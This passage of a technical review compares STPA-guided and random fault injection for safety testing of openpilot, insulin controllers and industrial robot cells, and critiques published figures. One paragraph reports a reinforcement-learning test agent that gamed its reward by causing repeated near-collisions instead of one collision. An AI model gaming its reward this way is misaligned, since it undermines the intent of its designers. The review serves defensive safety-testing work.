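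The published counts make it possible to correct for this. If each fault type keeps its hazard rate from the guided runs but is given its weight from the random runs, guided coverage falls from 35.8 to 31.4 per cent, and its advantage over random injection shrinks from 6.8 to 2.4 points.

The remaining difference varies widely between faults:

| Fault | Hazards per active fault, STPA triggers | Hazards per active fault, random times |
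|---|---|---|
| Wrong lane positions from the network | 99.8% | 78.3% |
| Rain in the camera image | 92.9% | 67.5% |
| Non-existent car on the radar | 21.9% | 14.2% |
| Wrong steering angle | 31.1% | 38.5% |
| Random errors in the radar data | 35.6% | 54.2% |
| Real car missing from the radar | 8.3% | 32.5% |

Guidance did best on wrong lane positions and rain, both of which affect steering. This is odd, because the researchers built the triggers from distance and speed, which are poor predictors of whether the car is about to leave its lane. A simpler explanation is that some random faults started too late. If their starting times were spread evenly over 30 seconds and the car needed about six seconds to drift out of its lane, a fifth of them would have had too little time to cause a hazard.

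Random injection did better on two of the radar faults, perhaps because its faults lasted longer. A guided fault ended when its context ended, whereas a random fault continued for the rest of the run. The experiment therefore varied both the start time and the duration of the faults, so its results cannot separate the two effects.

The measure could also favour guidance because the triggers and the hazards came from the same analysis. If a fault starts when the headway is already short, the car has less distance to lose before it is too close. The results tables don't include fault-free runs, so they don't show how often the car would have become too close anyway.

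Both sets of runs also checked only for H1, H2 and H3. If a fault made the car brake hard without stopping while another car was close behind, neither set would have counted a hazard. The comparison therefore could not measure what may be random injection's main strength, finding dangers that the analysts overlooked.

Rubaiyat and colleagues write that the advantage needs testing with more experiments. A better test would use more than five driving scenarios and give the faults the same duration in both sets. Repeating the same runs would not be enough, because the difference is already too large to be due to chance if the runs are independent.

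### Alerts and recovery

Random injection was better at finding hazards that the software fails to notice. More than half of the hazards in the random runs occurred without an alert, compared with 31 per cent in the guided runs. A large share of these came from the scenario in which the car ahead stopped, where 323 of the 431 hazards in the random runs occurred without an alert.

Openpilot raised only four kinds of alert during the guided experiments: steering at its limit, likely collision, missing radar data, and missing camera data. When radar or camera data stopped arriving, the program warned the driver and stopped operating without first slowing the car. This may be acceptable if the driver is alert, but a robot arm has no driver to take over, so its software needs to respond safely on its own.

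The simulation had no driver either, and a run counted as hazardous even if a person could have prevented the hazard after an alert. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) describes a later openpilot test platform that includes a driver-reaction simulator and automatic emergency braking. Researchers can use such a platform to test whether a warning or a backup system would have prevented the accident.

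### From test triggers to safety monitors

The same group later used unsafe contexts to build a monitor for controllers that dose insulin for people with diabetes (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021, *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*). The monitor checks each command before it reaches the pump and replaces any that would be unsafe in the current context.

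They started from STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, and wrote each unsafe context as a rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that change over time. For the robot cell, such a rule might be

$$G_{[t_0,t_e]}\big((D \leq \beta \wedge \text{closing}) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{fast}\big).$$

The symbol $G$ means the rule holds at every moment from $t_0$ to $t_e$. Whenever the gap $D$ between arm and worker is at most $\beta$ and is shrinking, the planner must not command a high speed. The analysis provides the form of the rule but not the value of $\beta$. Zhou and colleagues found such values by injecting faults to produce hazardous runs and fitting the thresholds closely to those runs, separately for each patient.

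The monitor was tested on two controllers, each with its own patient simulator, using 20 patient profiles in all. Its F1 score, which combines missed hazards and false alarms in one number, was up to 1.4 times that of the other monitors tested, including some based on medical guidelines and some on machine learning. The new monitor prevented hazards in 54 per cent of cases.

This work extends the driving study rather than replicating it, because it used fault injection to train and test the monitor. The method is attractive for a learned planner because the monitor needs only the controller's inputs and outputs. However, Zhou and colleagues assumed that the sensor data were correct or protected by other means. If the camera in the robot cell froze and the monitor used the same images, the monitor would also treat the cell as empty. It would need data from the safety controller's distance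 sensor or another independent source.

### A closer test on newer versions of openpilot

The 2018 scores no longer apply to openpilot. It now depends on Supercombo to drive, a network with millions of weights that combines camera, radar and GPS data. The network estimates the lane, the motion of the car ahead and the path openpilot's own car should follow. The earlier finding that wrong camera distances did no harm, for example, applied to a program that took its distances mainly from radar.

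*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022), also from the group behind the 2018 study, again found that choosing when to attack based on context produced more hazards than random strategies. The attacks were deliberate and also used strategically chosen corrupted values, so the results do not show how much timing alone matters for accidental faults.

*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a simulation study and the closest to a replication. The researchers injected faults into the network itself by flipping two bits in Supercombo's weights, an error that standard error-correcting memory can detect but not repair. Xugui Zhou, who led the insulin study, was one of the researchers, so the work is not fully independent of the original group.

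Zhao and colleagues varied both the time of the fault and the bits it affected. For the timing, they compared STPA contexts with random moments between 20 and 40 seconds into a one-minute run. For the bits, they compared random selection, selection from the 50 or 20 most important weights, and a search for the bits that changed the car's path most. The importance ranking followed a method that *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* had applied to openpilot and another driving agent.

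Each combination of bits and timing had 400 runs on openpilot 0.8.9, covering four driving scenarios and five intended effects, such as sudden acceleration. These are the shares of runs with a hazard:

| Choice of bits | Too close, random time | Too close, STPA context | Out of lane, random time | Out of lane, STPA context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| From the top 50 weights | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
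| From the top 20 weights | 3% | 1.5% | 1% | 1% |
| Search for harmful bits | 31% | 42.25% | 68% | 76% |

Without any fault, the car left its lane in 1 per cent of runs and never got too close. The first three methods therefore had almost no effect at any time. Zhao and colleagues write that context timing increased hazards and accidents across all methods, but their figures show an increase only for the bits found by the search. For bits from the top 20 weights, the share of runs in which the car got too close halved, a difference of only six runs.

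The study's main result is that its full method found 29.56 times as many critical faults as the strongest baseline. This figure matches the sum of the two hazard rates, 118.25 per cent, divided by the 4 per cent for the top 20 weights at random times. The sum exceeds 100 because a run can have both hazards. Most of the improvement came from the choice of bits. The search reached a sum of 99 per cent with random timing, almost 25 times the baseline, and STPA timing multiplied that by only about 1.2.

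However, the baseline was not completely random. Zhao and colleagues chose the window from 20 to 40 seconds because the car was moving fast during that time and had come closer to the car ahead. Starting times spread over the whole minute might have made the benefit of STPA timing look larger.

With the most harmful bits, context timing also reduced the average time from fault to hazard from 6.5 to 3.64 seconds. Part of this reduction comes from the trigger itself, which waits until the car is already near the limit. Context timing had a smaller effect on accidents than on hazards. Collisions with the car ahead rose from 21.5 to 24.5 per cent and side collisions from 59 to 61 per cent. Differences of this size could be due to chance in 400 runs.

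Zhao and colleagues also tested openpilot 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network with 16-bit weights. In two scenarios, flipping their chosen bits made the car get too close in 35 per cent of runs and leave its lane in 50 per cent. The newer network is therefore also vulnerable to well-chosen bit flips. They used only context timing, so the test doesn't show whether STPA timing makes a difference.

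### Breadth instead of a higher hazard rate

A guided campaign could be worthwhile even if it doesn't produce hazards more often, because it might cover more kinds of hazard. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, provide some evidence for this from simulated robot arms, which are closer to factory equipment than cars are. They derived their faults from published safety knowledge, not from STPA, so their results are evidence about structured testing in general.

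The experiments covered two learned robot controllers on six handling tasks. The faults included swapping the roles of two objects in an instruction, releasing an object before the receiver was ready, and delaying the commands to one arm. With equal test budgets, the structured tests exposed the robots to safety challenges about as often as randomly chosen valid tests did, but they covered more combinations of task, controller and fault type. In each of five repetitions, they included all 74 possible combinations, and 63 of these produced valid results.

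In 82 valid runs, the robot completed its task despite violating a safety requirement. Engineers who checked only whether the workpiece arrived would have missed these violations.

A hazard rate does not measure how varied the hazards are. If one campaign produces 100 near-collisions that all follow from the same frozen image, and another produces 20 with five different causes, the second gives engineers more to fix. Neither openpilot comparison counts distinct causes, so whether STPA guidance finds more varied hazards remains mostly untested.

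### What a factory can use

The method carries over to the robot cell more easily than the results do. The cell's engineers can trigger faults based on the distance between arm and worker and how fast it is shrinking, instead of headway and relative speed. How much this helps depends on how rare the dangerous context is and how long the fault lasts.

Suppose a simulated work cycle takes 60 seconds and the worker is close to the moving arm only from second 40 to second 43. A half-second camera freeze that starts at a random time overlaps with this period in about 6 per cent of runs. An STPA trigger can make it overlap in every run. If the fault instead lasts until the end of the cycle, a random start produces an overlap in 72 per cent of runs, so the trigger adds much less.

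This may also explain why random injection was so productive in the 2018 driving study. The car was always approaching or following another one, and the random faults lasted until the end of the run. By contrast, Jha and colleagues randomly injected 5,000 errors, mostly brief computing errors, into driving software and found no hazards. A factory where faults are short and workers rarely visit should benefit more from triggers than the openpilot results suggest, but engineers would have to test this prediction.

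The scores do not apply beyond this experiment because they depend on how many faults of each type Rubaiyat and colleagues chose to inject. The team planned 980 runs for a wrong camera distance and only 20 for an unavailable camera, numbers that do not reflect how often such faults occur on the road. Leaving out the harmless camera-distance faults would raise guided coverage from 35.8 to 42.2 per cent without any change to the car.

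To compare the two approaches in their own cell, engineers should inject the same faults for the same duration in both sets of runs and vary only the start time. They also need fault-free runs and checks for events outside the STPA hazard list, such as a workpiece flying out of the gripper. Even if the STPA-based triggers find more hazards, it makes sense to reserve some runs for injection at random times, because those runs can reach contexts that the analyst left out or wrongly marked as safe.

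## Searching for the dangerous faults that STPA leaves unspecified

An STPA trigger specifies roughly when a fault should start but leaves most other details open. For example, "The camera link freezes as the worker enters" leaves out how long the freeze lasts, which path the worker takes and whether the brakes are also worn. In the frozen-camera example, a difference of a few centimetres in the starting distance determined whether the arm could stop in time. Engineers can either try every combination or let an algorithm choose which runs to simulate.

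### The cost of trying everything

Suppose an STPA has narrowed a campaign in the robot cell to 6 types of fault. The engineers pick 10 durations, 20 start times and 50 paths that the worker might take. That makes

$$6 \times 10 \times 20 \times 50 = 60{,}000 \text{ runs},$$

which take 500 hours, or about three weeks, at 30 seconds each. Pairs of faults are out of reach. The 1,200 combinations of type, duration and start time form 719,400 pairs, and simulating each pair with all 50 paths would take about 34 years.

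Even the full grid can miss a hazard. If the 20 start times are spread evenly over a 30-second run, they are 1.5 seconds apart. The frozen camera is dangerous only if the freeze begins within a particular tenth of a second, so on any one path a start time has about a 1 in 14 chance of falling in that window. Random start times avoid the fixed gaps but are inefficient. If one run in 10,000 is hazardous, 500 random runs have only a 5 per cent chance of including one.

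### The search problem

Huck (2024), in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems*, treats hazard analysis as a search for worker behaviour that leads a simulated robot cell into an unsafe state. The same formulation works for faults if the search can choose those too:

| Element | Meaning in the robot cell |
|---|---|
| State $s$ | Positions and speeds of the arm and worker, the latest camera image and other variables |
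| Actions $(f, b)$ | A fault $f$, with its type, size, start and duration, and a worker behaviour $b$ |
| Simulator $M$ | Calculates the sequence of states that follows from a starting state $s_0$ and the chosen actions |
| Risk measure $r(s)$ | A number that rises as the cell gets closer to a hazard |
| Budget $N$ | The number of runs the engineers can afford |

The aim is to find, within $N$ runs, the actions that produce the highest risk at any moment:

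$$\max_{f,\,b}\; \max_i\; r(s_i), \quad \text{where } (s_0, s_1, \dots, s_k) = M(s_0, f, b).$$

The risk measure does most of the work. If each run returned only "safe" or "unsafe", the search would have nothing to go on until it found the first hazard by luck. Huck therefore uses a graded score for collisions between people and robots:

$$r(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v \leq 0.25 \text{ m/s} \\ e^{-D} & \text{if } v > 0.25 \text{ m/s and } D > 0 \\ 1 + F/F_{\max} & \text{if } v > 0.25 \text{ m/s and } D = 0 \end{cases}$$

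Here $v$ is the robot's speed, $D$ its distance from the person in metres, $F$ the estimated contact force and $F_{\max}$ the force permitted for the body part the robot hits. A moving arm 2 metres away scores 0.14, and one 10 centimetres away scores 0.90. Contact at half the permitted force scores 1.5. All three runs would pass a test that checked only the force limit, but the scores show which came closest to failing it.

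### Predicting the effect of a fault before simulating it

Jha and colleagues, whose 5,000 random injections into driving software caused no hazards, also built a method that predicts which faults are worth simulating. They called it Bayesian fault injection and tested it on Baidu's Apollo 3.0. It works in five steps:

1. Run each driving scenario without a fault and record the software's variables in every camera frame.
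2. Train a Bayesian network on fault-free runs and on runs with random faults. The links in the network follow the architecture of the driving software, for example from the planned throttle to the throttle command.
3. For each frame and each candidate fault, set the affected variable to its faulty value and calculate the most likely state of the car one step later.
4. Calculate the safety margin, which is the distance the car can travel without a collision minus its stopping distance. Keep the fault if the margin was positive before it and is zero or negative afterwards.
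5. Simulate only the faults that remain.

In the third step, the method also cuts the links between the faulty variable and its normal causes. In ordinary driving, a high throttle usually goes with an empty road. Without the cut, the network would treat an injected high throttle as evidence that the road was empty.

Each driving scenario had 2,400 frames and 41 fault types, giving 98,400 candidate faults. At nine minutes per simulation, simulating all of them would have taken 615 days per scenario. The Bayesian network picked out 561 critical faults from three scenarios in less than four hours. Simulating those took about 54 hours, and 460 of them caused a hazard. These 460 faults occurred in 68 of the 7,200 frames across the three scenarios, typically when the software first registered a pedestrian or when the car started to brake.

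Jha and colleagues report an acceleration of 3,690 times, which is 615 days divided by four hours. But the 615 days are for one scenario, while the four hours are for three and leave out 54 hours of simulation. Correcting for both gives a factor of about 760, which is still a large saving, though it doesn't count the runs that supplied the training data. At least one in about 640 candidate faults was hazardous, so random draws from the same list would have needed up to four days of simulation, on average, to find each hazardous fault.

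The 101 false alarms only wasted computing time. Missed faults are a bigger concern, and their number is unknown because the researchers did not simulate all the faults that the network rejected. Predicting only one step ahead could also miss slow-acting faults. In the robot cell, for example, a frozen image takes about 0.19 seconds, or almost four planner cycles, to become dangerous.

### Models that propose faults

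Jha and colleagues' network still has to go through a list of candidate faults, whereas a generative model can propose faults directly. *DELFASE* (2022) describes two neural networks trained against each other. The generator proposes faults, and the discriminator predicts how each would affect the safety requirements. Both learn from simulations during the campaign, so engineers do not need a dataset of earlier faults. The method found several critical faults without an exhaustive search. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) applies a similar idea to ordinary test inputs, training a generator to turn random numbers into inputs that violate a requirement.

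Moradi and Denil planned to give such a model more engineering knowledge. An engineer would first describe the system's operating modes, signal ranges and constraints in a Bayesian network. Simulations would then refine the probabilities, and the algorithm would rank possible faults, inject the most promising and update the ranking. Much of the training would use simplified, faster models of the system. This was a 2020 doctoral research plan without results, but the approach suits STPA well because context tables and control structures already contain much of the knowledge the engineer would have to supply.

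When engineers have access to a network's weights, they can also search inside the network for dangerous faults, as Gao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues did in their 2026 bit-flip studies. Such searches do not help with a frozen camera or a late stop command, which leave the weights unchanged.

### Learning from each run

Tree search and reinforcement learning treat the cell as a black box and use the score of each run to choose the next. They need neither a list of faults nor a model of how errors spread.

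In Monte Carlo tree search, the tree's branches are sequences of actions, such as "walk towards the arm, freeze the camera, reach in". Each round starts at the root and follows promising branches, adds an action not yet tried there, and completes the sequence with random actions. The simulator runs the sequence, and the algorithm adds the highest risk score to the record of every action along the branch. A common rule, known as UCT, selects the action $a$ with the largest value of

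$$\bar{r}_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar{r}_a$ is the average score of the runs that took action $a$, $n_a$ is their number, $n$ is the number of all runs that reached this point, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose one action has averaged 0.6 over ten runs and another 0.5 over two. With $c = 0.5$, the values are 0.85 and 1.06, so the search tries the second action again despite its lower average.

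Reinforcement learning replaces the tree with a policy that the algorithm adjusts after each batch of runs. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Akazaki, Liu and colleagues, 2018) explored it as a way to find requirement violations with fewer simulations. *Exploring Fault Parameter Space Using Reinforcement Learning-based Fault Injection* (Moradi, Oakes and colleagues, 2020) used it to choose the faults. Moradi and Denil say that, on a model of adaptive cruise control, it achieved higher fault coverage than random injection and found the first critical fault in fewer simulations. They call this validation limited and give no figures.

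### Hazards without a fault in the machine

In Huck's experiments on industrial robot cells, the search controls a simulated worker instead of injecting faults. The worker can combine six walking steps with six upper-body movements, which gives 36 possible actions and about 2.8 trillion possible sequences of eight actions.

Huck built six simulated cells and weakened the safeguards in each, for instance by shortening a safety distance. Tree search and random sampling each had ten attempts per cell to find the hazard, with up to 320 sequences per attempt. Random sampling failed in 7 of its 60 attempts and tree search in 1. That difference could be due to chance, but tree search was also faster in all six cells, needing 56 sequences on average compared with 105 for random sampling.

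In one robot cell, a sensor mat in front of the robot stops it when someone steps on the mat. The search found that the worker could walk around the mat and reach in from the side, a hazard that exists even when the mat and robot both work as designed. Engineers would miss it, however many faults they injected, if the simulated worker always walked across the mat. They should vary the worker's behaviour along with the faults, and include runs with no fault at all.

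Tree search failed to solve the same cell in one attempt. Reaching in from the right also led to a collision, but near the base of the robot, where it moves too slowly to exceed the force limit. This collision scored fairly high, so the search kept returning to it and never found the dangerous collision on the left.

A case study with a mobile robot on a shop floor revealed a different weakness. Huck used reinforcement learning to train a simulated worker, which learned to wait until the robot was passing and then step into a gap between its laser scanner zones. But when the algorithm rewarded the total risk over a run, the worker learned to cause one near-collision after another, because an actual collision would have ended the run and stopped further reward. This behaviour almost disappeared when the algorithm rewarded only the highest risk in each run.

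Guided search does not always find more than random sampling. Huck also simulated the same work in two versions of a gearbox assembly cell modelled on one in a German car plant, one without safeguards and one with a light curtain that responded too slowly. Random sampling found more unsafe sequences than tree search did in the cell without safeguards, where they were common, but tree search found more in the cell with the light curtain, where they were rare. Most factories should resemble the second cell, since a machine with common and obvious hazards is unlikely to reach a fault-injection campaign.

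### Letting a formal model choose the runs

Tree search begins with no information about the work being done. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) adds a first layer that uses this information. It models the worker, the robot and the unsafe states as simple automata, which are diagrams of states and the events that lead from one to another. It then repurposes an algorithm normally used to design controllers. Given a set of goal states, the algorithm keeps every sequence of events that can still reach one of them. With collisions as the goal states, it finds all the event sequences in the model that could end in a collision.

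The automata contain no durations, so in the model a safety stop may come before or after the worker enters the workspace. The list therefore includes every order of events that might be dangerous. The second layer simulates these sequences to find which ones are dangerous. It prescribes only the worker's actions, and the simulation determines the robot's response, including how long the robot takes to stop.

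One test cell had a laser scanner and a button that overrode it. The first layer took less than a second to compute and produced 22 unsafe sequences of up to ten events each. In one, the worker starts the robot in override mode, fetches a part and places it in front of the moving robot.

Huck and colleagues compared this method with tree search and random sampling in this cell and in the gearbox cell without safeguards. Each method had 500 simulation runs, about half an hour of computing, and the researchers repeated every test ten times. The two-layer method found the most unsafe sequences in both cells. The two layers did not always agree, though:

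| | Scanner cell | Gearbox cell |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in both layers | 22 | 44 |
| Unsafe only in the formal model (false alarm) | 0 | 39 |
| Unsafe only in simulation (missed alarm) | 1 | 11 |

In the gearbox cell, simulation confirmed only 53 per cent of the formal model's warnings. False alarms waste some simulation runs, but missed alarms are more serious. In one missed case, which the formal model was too coarse to include, the worker bent over the workpiece and pressed the start button with an elbow, and the robot hit the worker's head. The count of 11 is a minimum because it includes only hazards that appeared in a simulation.

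Huck and colleagues suggest dividing the budget between the two-layer method and a search that uses simulation alone. The same advice applies to STPA, because its context table plays much the same role as the formal model and would also omit the elbow if the analyst did not think of it.

### Starting the search from an unsafe control action

An unsafe control action can supply both the risk measure and the starting state. In the frozen-camera example, the unsafe control action was a missing stop command, and the stop had to come before the gap fell below 0.395 metres. Engineers can therefore score each run by the margin

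$$m = D_{\text{stop}} - 0.395 \text{ metres},$$

where $D_{\text{stop}}$ is the true gap when the planner commands the stop. The search tries to make $m$ as small as possible, and a negative value means that the unsafe control action has occurred. In line with STPA's worst-case assumption, the score ignores the safety controller. For a freeze of 0.3 seconds, leaving aside the planner's 50-millisecond cycle, the margins are:

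| Gap when the freeze begins | Gap at the stop command | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0.80 m | +0.405 m |
| 1.2 m | 0.57 m | +0.175 m |
| 1.1 m | 0.47 m | +0.075 m |
| 1.0 m | 0.37 m | −0.025 m |
| 0.9 m | 0.27 m | −0.125 m |
| 0.7 m | 0.80 m | +0.405 m |

Between 1.2 and 0.9 metres, the margin falls steadily, so the search can move towards a hazard before finding one. Outside the range from 0.8 to 1.43 metres, the freeze has no effect and the score cannot guide the search. The arm and worker cross this range in 0.3 seconds, so few random start times fall within it.

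Engineers can solve this problem by saving the state of the simulation just before the worker comes within range and starting every run from there. If each run then takes 3 seconds instead of 30, they can do ten times as many runs in the same computing time. The saved state has to come from an actual run of the simulation and include the planner's stored images, or the search may find hazards that could never occur in the cell.

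Searching separately for each unsafe control action also helps to find more varied hazards. An algorithm that maximises one score tends to find the same hazard repeatedly. In the mobile robot study, guided search caused far more collisions than random sampling, but the collisions were only slightly more diverse. Giving each unsafe control action a fixed number of runs prevents the search from using them all on the hazard that is easiest to find.

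Zhao and colleagues' 2026 experiments on openpilot combined STPA contexts with a search for harmful bits, but they concern a car. In production, the robot-cell studies by Huck and colleagues come closest. They include a simulator, a search and a risk measure, but the measure is based on collision distances and forces instead of unsafe control actions, and the studies tested conventional safeguards instead of a learned planner. Adding STPA would require little new tooling, because the unsafe state in their formal model of the scanner cell, a running robot while the worker is in the shared workspace, already resembles the context of an unsafe control action.

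### Whether the faults are realistic

A search that maximises risk will tend towards extreme scenarios. It might combine a two-second freeze with failed brakes and a worker sprinting at the arm, which a plant manager could reasonably say will never happen. If most of the results are like this, engineers will stop reading them.

One remedy is to limit what the search can try. Jha and colleagues only doubled or halved values such as speed, because the driving software might have detected larger errors as faults. Huck used an automaton to restrict the worker to feasible sequences of actions, so that the worker could not put down a part before picking it up. Limits on walking speed and reach serve the same purpose.

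Engineers can also use an extreme result to find the mildest fault that still causes the hazard. In the frozen-camera example, they could shorten the freeze until the arm just stops in time, which happens at about 0.19 seconds. They may then be able to use the factory's network logs to check whether the camera link ever freezes for more than 0.19 seconds, instead of having to judge whether a two-second freeze is realistic.

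Field data can also enter the calculation directly. In importance sampling, engineers choose dangerous faults more often than they occur in practice and correct for this afterwards. *ISimDL* (2023) uses the technique to speed up the search for faults that silently corrupt a neural network's output. If $p(f)$ is the probability of a fault in the field and $q(f)$ the probability of choosing it in the campaign, the estimated hazard rate over $n$ runs is

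$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j\,\frac{p(f_j)}{q(f_j)},$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if run $j$ ended in a hazard and 0 otherwise. Suppose one freeze in 1,000 is long, but half the runs in the campaign use a long freeze. Each hazard in those runs then counts as only 0.002. This correction requires known values of $q$, which are hard to obtain for a tree search that changes its choices after every run. For the same reason, 500 guided runs without a hazard do not put a statistical limit on the hazard rate, whereas 500 random runs would.

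Realism limits on the search can also exclude real hazards. If a factory has logged 3,000 camera freezes and none lasted longer than 0.19 seconds, up to 0.1 per cent of freezes could still last longer, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At ten freezes a day, a longer freeze could occur as often as once every 100 days on average.

Data on people are even scarcer. Huck left probabilities out of the risk measure partly because a model of how likely workers are to behave in a certain way needs a lot of data and is valid only for the task the data came from. European law also requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse, which surely includes walking around a sensor mat to save a few steps. It is therefore safer, during the search, to exclude only what is physically impossible, and to judge afterwards how likely the remaining results are.

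## What has been built and tested for production systems

No published study appears to have used STPA to guide fault injection in a factory. Six searches in October 2026, three of a preprint archive and three of the web, combined the names of the two methods with terms such as "robot", "manufacturing", "process control" and "digital twin". They found factory studies that use only one of the methods, and studies that use both on machines outside factories. Companies may have combined the methods in factories without publishing the work, or researchers may have described it in other terms.

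### A welding cell tested against STPA hazards

The closest match is *SASSI* (Lesage and Alexander, 2021), which used STPA to guide simulated tests of an industrial cell where an arm carries small metal assemblies from a workbench to a spot welder and back. The real cell has walls to keep people out, but the researchers removed them in the simulation and relied on a presence sensor that stops the arm when the operator enters.

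They turned three hazards and two unsafe control actions into formulas that software could check after each run. The hazards were a collision, breaking the speed limit for a region, and moving too fast near a person or object. The unsafe control actions were moving while something obstructs the cell and stopping before reaching the target. Each formula gives a score between 0 and 1. For moving too fast near someone, the score of a run $c$ is

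$$\text{Occurs}(c) = \max_t \min\big(d(t), s(t)\big),$$

where $d(t)$ rises as the arm gets closer and $s(t)$ rises as it approaches and passes the speed limit. An arm that is fast only when far away and slow only when close scores low, because both values have to be high at the same moment.

Six search methods each had 1,000 runs in which to vary the positions of the arm and operator and whether the arm's speed restriction was active. All six produced every hazard and unsafe control action on the list, so random search did as well as the guided methods. Lesage and Alexander point out that hazards were easy to find in their cell, and only one method found any configuration with neither a hazard nor an unsafe control action. Huck saw a similar pattern in his gearbox cell without safeguards.

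The more useful result was that hazards often occurred without any of the monitored unsafe control actions. Neither of the two monitored actions concerned speed, so neither could precede a speed violation. In other runs, the operator collided with a motionless arm. Lesage and Alexander attribute this to their control structure, which had no controller for the operator and therefore no unsafe control action for the operator's movements. However, the operator stayed in one place during each run, so the simulator may have started some runs with the operator and arm already touching.

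One of the six searches came close to fault injection by disabling the presence sensor's stop. Its lowest score was 14.64 out of 32, compared with 0 or 1 for the other searches. But the stop was disabled for the whole run, and the fault had no trigger and no cause taken from a loss scenario. The arm also moved between programmed points, so the tests did not involve a learned controller.

### Combined studies outside the factory

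The most detailed industrial plan is for warehouse robots. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) presents an STPA of Amazon robots that carry goods at up to 2 m/s and use a neural network to combine laser and camera data. The analysis leads to eight safety requirements, each with a pass criterion and a test method. Fault injection is the planned test method for one requirement, that the robot must slow to 0.5 m/s within two seconds when it detects unfamiliar inputs, drift or a degraded sensor. To pass, the robot must do this in every injected case.

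A robot could meet that criterion and still run into someone. If it slows evenly from 2 to 0.5 m/s over two seconds, it travels 2.5 metres, far enough to hit a person who was 2 metres ahead when the fault occurred. The same analysis limits robots to 1 m/s within 2 metres of a person. Another requirement makes the robot stop after it detects a person within braking distance, but that detection depends on the perception that the fault has degraded. In March 2026 the project was still at the stage of analysis, design and simulation, and Negri had not yet scheduled a pilot with ten robots.

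Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, tested a simulated drone with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Unlike the RAVEN II researchers, who started from loss scenarios and then tested them, they also used test flights to find loss scenarios. Their method lists sensor noise, delays and slow actuators as disturbances to inject, but they report results only for wind and different arrangements of trees. The drone got past a tree in every flight without wind, in 95 per cent of flights in 4.5 m/s wind and in 55 per cent in 9 m/s wind.

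Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s. If they ran 20 flights at every wind speed, as they did at the speeds they plotted, a single failure at one speed is compatible with a true failure rate of about 20 per cent. Even in still air, the drone sometimes came within 0.25 metres of the tree, which they had defined as a hazard.

### Faulty joint sensors beside a worker's hands

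Ma, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *A Time-series Data Generation Tool for Risk Assessment of Robotic Applications*, built an injector for factory tasks in which a person works next to a robot. They presented it at ESREL 2025, a safety and reliability conference. The tool uses the robot simulator Gazebo and the Robot Operating System (ROS), software that passes messages between a robot's programs. It has three main parts:

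- **Scene generator:** fits a seven-joint arm with a drill or welding tool, varies the workpiece, and places two hands at random positions outside its edges.
- **Online fault injector:** adds a constant offset (bias) or random noise to the position reading of one joint while the arm is working. The size, duration and joint are random.
- **Monitor:** calculates the distance between the tool and the centre of each hand, and records a safety violation when it is less than 0.2 metres.

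They ran 100 trials for each task, half with bias and half with noise:

| Fault | Task | Samples recorded | Samples with a fault | Samples with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Welding | 107,138 | 13,301 | 1,402 |
| Bias | Drilling | 102,682 | 13,564 | 1,092 |
| Noise | Welding | 86,705 | 14,187 | 0 |
| Noise | Drilling | 86,415 | 12,690 | 0 |

A bias often made the arm accelerate unexpectedly. In one welding trial, the arm accelerated shortly after the fault began and then collided. Noise usually prevented the path planner from finding a path until the noise stopped, so the arm waited or skipped a step. This planner was conventional software, and a learned planner might react differently because a neural network produces an output for almost any input unless another program checks the input first.

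The table counts samples rather than accidents, so the 1,402 violations in welding could come from one arm that stayed near a hand or from dozens of brief approaches. Ma and colleagues do not say how many of the 50 trials were affected. With noise, there were no violations in 100 trials, so the true share of trials with a violation is probably below 3 per cent, at least for similar faults and scenes.

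The tool has a realistic task, injected faults and a hazard monitor, but no STPA and no learned controller. Its faults start at times unrelated to where the hands are. Adding STPA triggers should be fairly easy because the monitor already calculates the distance to the hands. Engineers could, for example, start a bias when the arm's tool is half a metre from a hand and moving towards it. They should also replace the fixed 0.2-metre limit with one that depends on the arm's speed.

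### A tabletop production line

*From Classical to Advanced Risk Methods* (Morozov, Fabarisov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of a flexible production line for circuit boards that some of the same researchers at the University of Stuttgart and BAuA built. Small boxes with screens represent component stores, machines that mount the components, soldering stations and the end of the line. Users arrange the boxes under a camera, and a computer identifies the layout and builds a matching risk model. Each machine has three settings and fails less often on the more expensive ones.

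The demonstrator uses a different risk method for each of three tasks:

- **Fault trees** examine backup machines. In one layout with three mounting machines, the tree showed that a backup for one supply of memory modules could improve reliability and reduce costs.
- **Stochastic Petri nets** represent the line as tokens that move between states at random times. They can model parallel branches and temporary failures, and calculate the probability of completing a given number of boards.
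- **Probabilistic model checking** calculates the probability of chains of events, such as a soldering failure that overheats a board and creates a burn risk.

According to Morozov and colleagues, fault trees take seconds to calculate, Petri nets take minutes, and model checking can take hours and needs the most data and expertise. They recommend combining the methods. Their comparison consists mostly of ratings such as "limited" and "supported", and they do not report failure probabilities or costs for the layouts.

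The methods include neither STPA nor fault injection. The software simulates failures using a probability for each machine, but it does not corrupt a running controller. The project's goal, according to the University of Stuttgart's page *RA-CPS*, is to analyse industrial systems that use machine learning, but none of the modelled machines contains a learned component.

The demonstrator addresses likelihood, which STPA and fault injection do not. Injection tests could supply some of the probabilities that such a model needs.

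### A safety envelope around a learned planner

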